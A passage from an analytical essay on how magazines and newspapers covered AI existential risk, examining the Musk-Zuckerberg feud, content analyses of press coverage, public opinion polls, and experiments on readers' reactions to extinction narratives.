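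Dowd appears in the emails in April 2016, nearly a year before her article. Alex Thompson of *The New York Times*, where Dowd was a columnist, wrote to Musk's aide Sam Teller on her behalf to ask if Musk had any reaction to comments by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook. Since Dowd's interview with Musk, Zuckerberg had called fears like Musk's "hysterical" and criticized people who "fearmonger." Thompson added that Zuckerberg thought machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up," and that disaster from AI was much less likely than disaster from disease or violence.

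Musk replied without insult that powerful technologies are double-edged, and gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned "incredibly negative." He said it was wise to be cautious and to keep any one company or person from controlling AI, which was why he had helped create OpenAI. Newser confirms that Dowd covered Zuckerberg "throwing shade" at Musk, but doesn't mention this reply.

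Asking someone to respond to criticism is ordinary, fair reporting, but it can also help turn two separate opinions into a quarrel. Musk and Zuckerberg didn't have to address each other, since a reporter could relay their remarks.

### Musk against Zuckerberg

On July 15, 2017, four months after Dowd's article, Musk spoke to a meeting of US governors. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that Musk called for regulation before a disaster instead of after one. He argued that if one company paused to check that its AI was safe, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster, so only a regulator could make "all the teams in the game" pause together.

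Musk expected robots to be able to do every job, but he was more worried about AI that operated through computer networks. He gave the hypothetical example of an AI that raised the value of defense investments by starting a war with hacking and disinformation. Bostrom's smile example makes the same argument, that a machine could pursue an ordinary goal in a terrible way. According to Morris, AI took up only a small part of the hour.

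Eight days later, Zuckerberg took viewers' questions in a live broadcast from his backyard. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*, called Zuckerberg's comments on Musk's views "a scorching criticism." Zuckerberg said he didn't understand the "naysayers" and found them "pretty irresponsible." On July 25, Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited."

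Reporters enjoyed Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, opened with "Popcorn, please" and described Musk's tweet as "the latest punch." Reuters' *Geek fight! Musk says Zuckerberg naive about killer robots* (2017) presented the exchange as a "war of words" over whether robots would become smart enough to kill people. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) began Musk's side with his remark to the governors that people won't know how to react until they see "robots going down the street killing people." Musk was complaining that the danger seemed too abstract to the public, but out of context the line reads like a forecast.

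*Fortune* published Lui's and Samuelson's stories two and a half hours apart, and a third the next day. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, covered a post in which Zuckerberg praised AI's promise for healthcare and self-driving cars. "Normally, this wouldn't be noteworthy," Vanian wrote. AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) closes by describing a Musk startup that planned to connect brains to computers and an AI "butler" that Zuckerberg had made for his home.

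Musk and Zuckerberg held largely compatible positions, though reporters set them against each other. Musk was building self-driving cars, so he already accepted that AI could be useful in them. Zuckerberg had acknowledged that machines might not stay subservient if people made a serious mistake. They disagreed about how likely such a mistake was and whether it deserved attention ahead of disease and violence. Calling one man an optimist and the other a pessimist doesn't help answer those questions.

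In June 2018, Cade Metz went back to the origins of Zuckerberg and Musk's disagreement in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and their feud over killer robots*. Zuckerberg thought Musk was being an alarmist, and invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto on November 19, 2014. Two other Facebook executives joined them to discuss AI, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The contrary arguments of the two leading Silicon Valley Innovators*. So the two men had argued about AI over dinner more than two years before they traded insults in public.

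Two days after Metz's report appeared, Berninger (2018) complained in *NYTimes*, a message to a technology mailing list, that the newspaper was pretending the "feud" represented the two sides of the AI debate. In his view, the coverage left out people who doubted that a "Singularity," a point at which machines surpass people, was coming at all, while both men promoted the idea, one as a promise and the other as a threat. Berninger was unfair to Zuckerberg, who had said in 2016 that he didn't expect machines to become "superhuman." But he was right that two executives are a poor sample of a scientific debate. A later Fox News story about Musk and Facebook cites AI researchers who called Musk's comments "inappropriate" and advised the public not to take them too seriously. The researchers are unnamed, and Fox took this from a CNBC article.

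IT Business Edge's *Rise of the Machines Likely Will Conclude with Victory of the Machines* (2017) took the opposite view. It called the exchange a "billionaire nerd fight" but said that it concerned "an exceedingly important issue" and deserved attention. Vanian's story is some evidence for this view, because *Fortune*'s readers would probably not have heard about Zuckerberg's post without the quarrel. Morris's story is evidence against the idea that the subject needed a quarrel to find an audience, since he had reported Musk's case for regulation, including the point about competition, a week before the quarrel began. The additional stories that the quarrel prompted were mostly about the quarrel itself.

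### The four articles compared

Other writers' accounts show fairly clearly whom each article was about and what danger it described. They are less reliable on how much each article covered skeptics, because they may leave out a critic whom the original discussed at length.

| Article | Central figure | Danger described | Skeptics in other writers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | Bostrom, a philosopher | Extinction, if people manage the development of true AI badly | None |
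| Friend, 2016 | Altman, a startup investor | AI that attacks, as one of three disasters; conflict with machines unless people merge with them | None |
| Dowd, 2017 | Musk, an industrialist | AI that goes rogue, perhaps after a rival creates it by accident | Zuckerberg, Ng and critics of Musk's motives |
| Friend, 2018 | No single person; the authors of several books | AGI far beyond human abilities | None |

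Three of the four articles center on a man who was worried about AI, and two of those men were running an organization trying to build it. The articles presented the danger differently depending on the man. Accounts of Khatchadourian's profile describe it in terms of odds and consequences, while accounts of Dowd's article place it in Silicon Valley and name who might be responsible. There is little about near-term harms. Conn, Newser and Clancy mention none, and Friend's 2016 profile presents job losses alongside Altman's cheerful plan for a stipend.

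Opposition is most visible in Dowd's article, but the critics in it were commenting on Musk, since the article was a profile of him. Friend's 2018 essay did not center on one person, so a skeptic's argument could have been presented on its own there. Deric Bownds's blog post about the essay mentioned only authors who thought that AGI was inevitable.

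## What newspapers printed about AI and what readers believed

All four magazine articles discussed the possibility that AI could endanger humanity, and it was the main subject of three. Newspapers of the same years rarely gave it that much attention. Several groups of researchers have done content analyses, coding a sample of texts by fixed rules and counting the results, and found far more about products and companies than about extinction.

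### Five American newspapers, 2009–2018

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Chuan, Tsai and Cho, comes closest to covering the years of the magazine articles. They searched *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post* for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018, and reported 2,485 articles, 1,475 of them from *The New York Times*. Their counts for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the count for the *Los Angeles Times*, so they may have added that paper twice. They then drew a random sample of 399 articles, in proportion to the number from each paper and year. Coverage grew so quickly that, judging from their yearly percentages, about 356 of the 399 came from 2015 or later.

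Three graduate students assigned each of the 399 articles one main topic. Business and the economy came first with 143 articles, which the paper gives as 35.1 percent, although the correct figure is 35.8. Science and technology had 96 and politics 49. Threats came fourth with 34 articles, or 8.5 percent, ahead of ethics with 25. Chuan and colleagues did not limit "threat" to existential risk, so the share of articles mainly about extinction was probably smaller. But an article mainly about business or science could mention extinction in passing and not be counted among the 34.

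Half of the 34 threat articles also discussed benefits of AI. Among the business articles, 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. Chuan and colleagues reported that 52.9 percent of all articles in the sample mentioned a benefit and 47.6 percent a risk. Their cross-tabulation gives 195 articles with benefits and 188 with risks, an even smaller gap. Both pairs of figures count against the idea that newspapers were mostly frightening people.

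The coders also used a three-point scale to rate how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit did. Threats to human existence, runaway AI and unforeseeable dangers scored low. A reporter can interview someone who has lost a job to a machine, but the case for existential risk is an argument about the future, which takes space to explain. Khatchadourian had room to set out Bostrom's reasoning about odds and consequences, but someone writing a short news item about Bostrom could probably have fitted in only a phrase like "end of the human race."

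People from companies appeared as sources in 64.7 percent of the articles and scientists in 29.1 percent. These figures partly support Sofge's earlier complaint that reporters kept quoting famous people who did not study AI. But the usual non-scientist source was someone from a business, who was more likely to be selling AI than warning about it. Friend and Dowd followed the newspapers' habit of turning to industry when they chose Altman and Musk, although these two warned about AI, which was less common among industry sources.

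The profiles by Khatchadourian and Dowd were also unusual in form, because each covered a threat to everyone through one man's life and opinions. Newspaper articles about threats tended to discuss AI in general and its effects on society, while articles on business and entertainment more often focused on individuals.

Chuan and colleagues sampled no magazines, so their figures cannot show whether *The New Yorker* and *Vanity Fair* were unusual among magazines. They also state that they assume no causal relationship between coverage and public opinion.

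### Longer and wider samples

Fear of losing control of AI was already growing in *The New York Times* before Friend wrote about Altman. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles, from January 1986 to May 2016, for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had said in 2015 that he saw no great risk, but he and Fast paid online workers to judge the paragraphs instead of doing it themselves. Three workers read each of more than 8,000 paragraphs.

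Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and "doomsday" became one of the keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. But the share started very low, and the workers who labeled the articles found only 231 such mentions in the whole period. That number may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if one worker out of three saw it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

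They found a similar rise in comments on Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Three of the four magazine articles appeared after their data end, so those three cannot have caused the increase. The writers were writing about a worry that had already been spreading for years.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, relied mostly on software to group 3,098 articles by similar vocabulary. The articles appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and the technology site Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. The analysis produced 14 frames, including business, healthcare, weapons and self-driving cars, but none for existential threat. The largest frame, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture," whose typical words included "fiction" and "story."

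Nguyen and Hekman's results don't show that the four outlets ignored extinction. Each article went into only one group, so a warning about superintelligence could easily have ended up under research, governance or robots in culture. Nguyen and Hekman also searched for four risks (bias, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation) and found at least one in more than half of the articles, but they had no search terms for extinction. Their results are better evidence about near-term harms, which became more prominent as the number of articles rose to a peak in 2018 and the tone grew more critical.

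They also found that Cade Metz, who reported on the dinner between Musk and Zuckerberg, wrote close to 200 of the articles for *Wired* and *The New York Times*. A regular reader of either could have seen dozens of his articles on AI for each long magazine profile.

Researchers in Britain made the opposite complaint to Sofge's. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Brennen and Nielsen analyzed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. They concluded that reporters often amplified companies' claims about the value of AI and paid little attention to disputes about its effects. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Right-leaning outlets emphasized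 economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics and discrimination.

Sofge and the British researchers could both be right. It takes little work to turn a company's announcement into a story or to put a frightening headline on an open letter, but there were many more announcements than open letters.

A smaller American study found danger in a larger share of coverage. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) coded 64 items from three newspapers and CNN, all from 2007 to 2017 and with AI in the headline or opening. She found AI framed as social progress in 43 of them (67 percent, though the thesis prints 57) and as science running out of control in 21 (33 percent). She counted any appearance of a frame, whereas the 8.5 percent from the five newspapers covers only main topics. Her "out of control" frame also included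 many dangers short of extinction. She and a second coder agreed on that frame in more than 80 percent of the items they both coded, but she warned that much of this agreement may have been due to chance.

### Coverage since 2021

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They found very few from 2010 to 2015, then a rise from about 2016 to a peak in 2019. Coverage then declined until it jumped sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The magazine articles of 2015–2018 therefore reached readers when the subject was still fairly new to the daily press.

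Vicsek and colleagues chose 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the quiet year before ChatGPT, to read more closely. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers mostly used them to criticize exaggeration.

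Vicsek and colleagues also found that 71 percent of articles mainly stressed benefits when they quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent when they quoted no such person. Altman and Musk do not fit this pattern, since both had a stake in AI and still talked to magazine writers about how it might go wrong.

Two larger studies extend the record to October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, beginning in January 2022. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. Of the 16,312 articles it found, 50.6 percent included a societal risk such as job losses or political manipulation, and 7.24 percent included an existential risk. The articles that included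 an existential risk numbered about 1,180, less than 3 percent of all those collected.

Chuan and colleagues measured something different, so this is not evidence that interest in extinction has fallen since their count. The newer figure also depends on a model's labels. Allaham and colleagues compared those labels with their own for 1,060 summaries and found that the model had put about 15 percent into plainly wrong categories. Paywalls and dead links kept them from collecting most of the articles they had identified, so their sample favors outlets that are free to read.

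Right-leaning outlets included existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at 7,893 articles from American outlets. Its category for failures and limits of AI systems included both chatbot errors and human extinction. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or escape human control.

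### What Americans told pollsters

Many Americans were already worried about AI in 2015, though few had heard much about it. In a Monmouth University poll that year, summarized by Obozintsev, only 12 percent had read or heard "a lot" about recent developments. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the most detailed survey of the period, Zhang and Dafoe had the polling firm YouGov question 2,000 adults between June 6 and 14, 2018, a few weeks after Friend's essay on fear of AI appeared. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

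| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, 2015 | How worried are you that AI could threaten humanity? | 16% very, 28% somewhat, 28% not too, 27% not at all |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Is AI "humanity's greatest threat"? | 50% agree, 31% disagree |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | What would high-level machine intelligence do for humanity? | 12% extremely bad, 22% on balance bad, 21% on balance good, 5% extremely good |

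Morning Consult asked people to accept or reject a dramatic statement, while Zhang and Dafoe offered a range of outcomes and mentioned possible human extinction only at the far end, so these results do not show that fear rose to 50 percent in 2017 and fell sharply a year later. Another pollster could get a positive result from the same public. In a 2016 CBS News poll, 53 percent said it was important to advance AI, 15 percent called it dangerous, and another 4 percent thought it would make God angry.

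The median respondent in 2018 gave a 54 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within ten years, by 2028. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that a pilot survey in July 2017 used a different definition and got similar results, so the wording alone does not explain the result.

Still, of the 13 problems that Zhang and Dafoe presented for governments and companies to manage, respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy as the most important and the most likely to affect people around the world within ten years. Their priorities therefore looked more like the newspapers' than Bostrom's or Musk's. They may not have got them from the newspapers, since many would have had direct experience of data breaches and fake news.

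Zhang and Dafoe worked at a center within Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had a stake in the subject. They registered their analysis in advance to avoid choosing convenient results afterward. They reported more support than opposition both for AI research in general (41 percent to 22) and for high-level machine intelligence (31 to 27).

### Experiments on readers

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether reading something changed people's opinions, because a survey can only record what they think. In March 2018, Obozintsev gave each of 176 university students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognizes emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. The third described both, and the fourth described neither.

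She then asked the students how they felt, how safe they thought AI was, and how much they worried that it could threaten human existence, among other questions. The version with dangers did not make them more afraid or worried. Her only significant result was that presenting benefits and dangers together raised enthusiasm and hope. She suggested that students found the benefits more believable when the writer also admitted the risks. She may be right, but she ran about 36 statistical tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would come out significant by chance.

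The students were mostly white and female, and Obozintsev did not check whether they had read the article. The article described near-term harms, so the experiment did not test the effect of stories about extinction. When an open question asked what AI brought to mind, students in all four groups wrote answers like "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies," so an article about insurance fees was unlikely to add much to the fears they already had from films.

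Zhang and Dafoe tested a message about AI's threat to humanity in a set of questions on military competition with China. It did not change respondents' views on whether the United States should invest more in military AI or cooperate with China. A different message, about the risks of an arms race, slightly reduced support for military investment. The first message's lack of effect doesn't prove that respondents dismissed it, because people may accept that a danger exists without knowing what it implies for a particular policy.

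Critics of articles like Dowd's often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained greater throughout. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi says public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

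Hoes was unsympathetic to the existential argument. When she announced the results, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom," a phrase that the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls obnoxious while accepting her finding. Any bias she had would have worked against the result she published. But she and Gilardi measured the concerns of individual readers. Warnings about extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in governments, which have limited time.

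Worry also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that jobs, relationships and mental health are better subjects. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the researchers work for organizations that want more public involvement in AI policy, so they were looking for messages that motivate people, which may not be the messages that inform people best.

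None of this research isolates the effect of a single magazine article. A headline takes seconds to read and Obozintsev's articles were short, while Lashinsky took two weeks to read Friend's profile of Altman. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment needed to measure the effect of Dowd's article, which would have meant giving it to a random half of a group in the spring of 2017 and questioning everybody some weeks later. The comparison would also have depended on the other half not having heard about the article from *Fortune*.

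The surveys cannot show whether Friend's essay changed public opinion. Zhang and Dafoe conducted theirs soon after it appeared, but they had no matching survey from just before it for comparison. If one American adult in a hundred had read the essay, their sample would have contained about 20 readers, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Those readers would also have differed from other people in education and income, both of which predicted support for AI in the survey. And if an article mattered mainly because a few officials, donors or future researchers read it, a poll of the general public would miss its influence.
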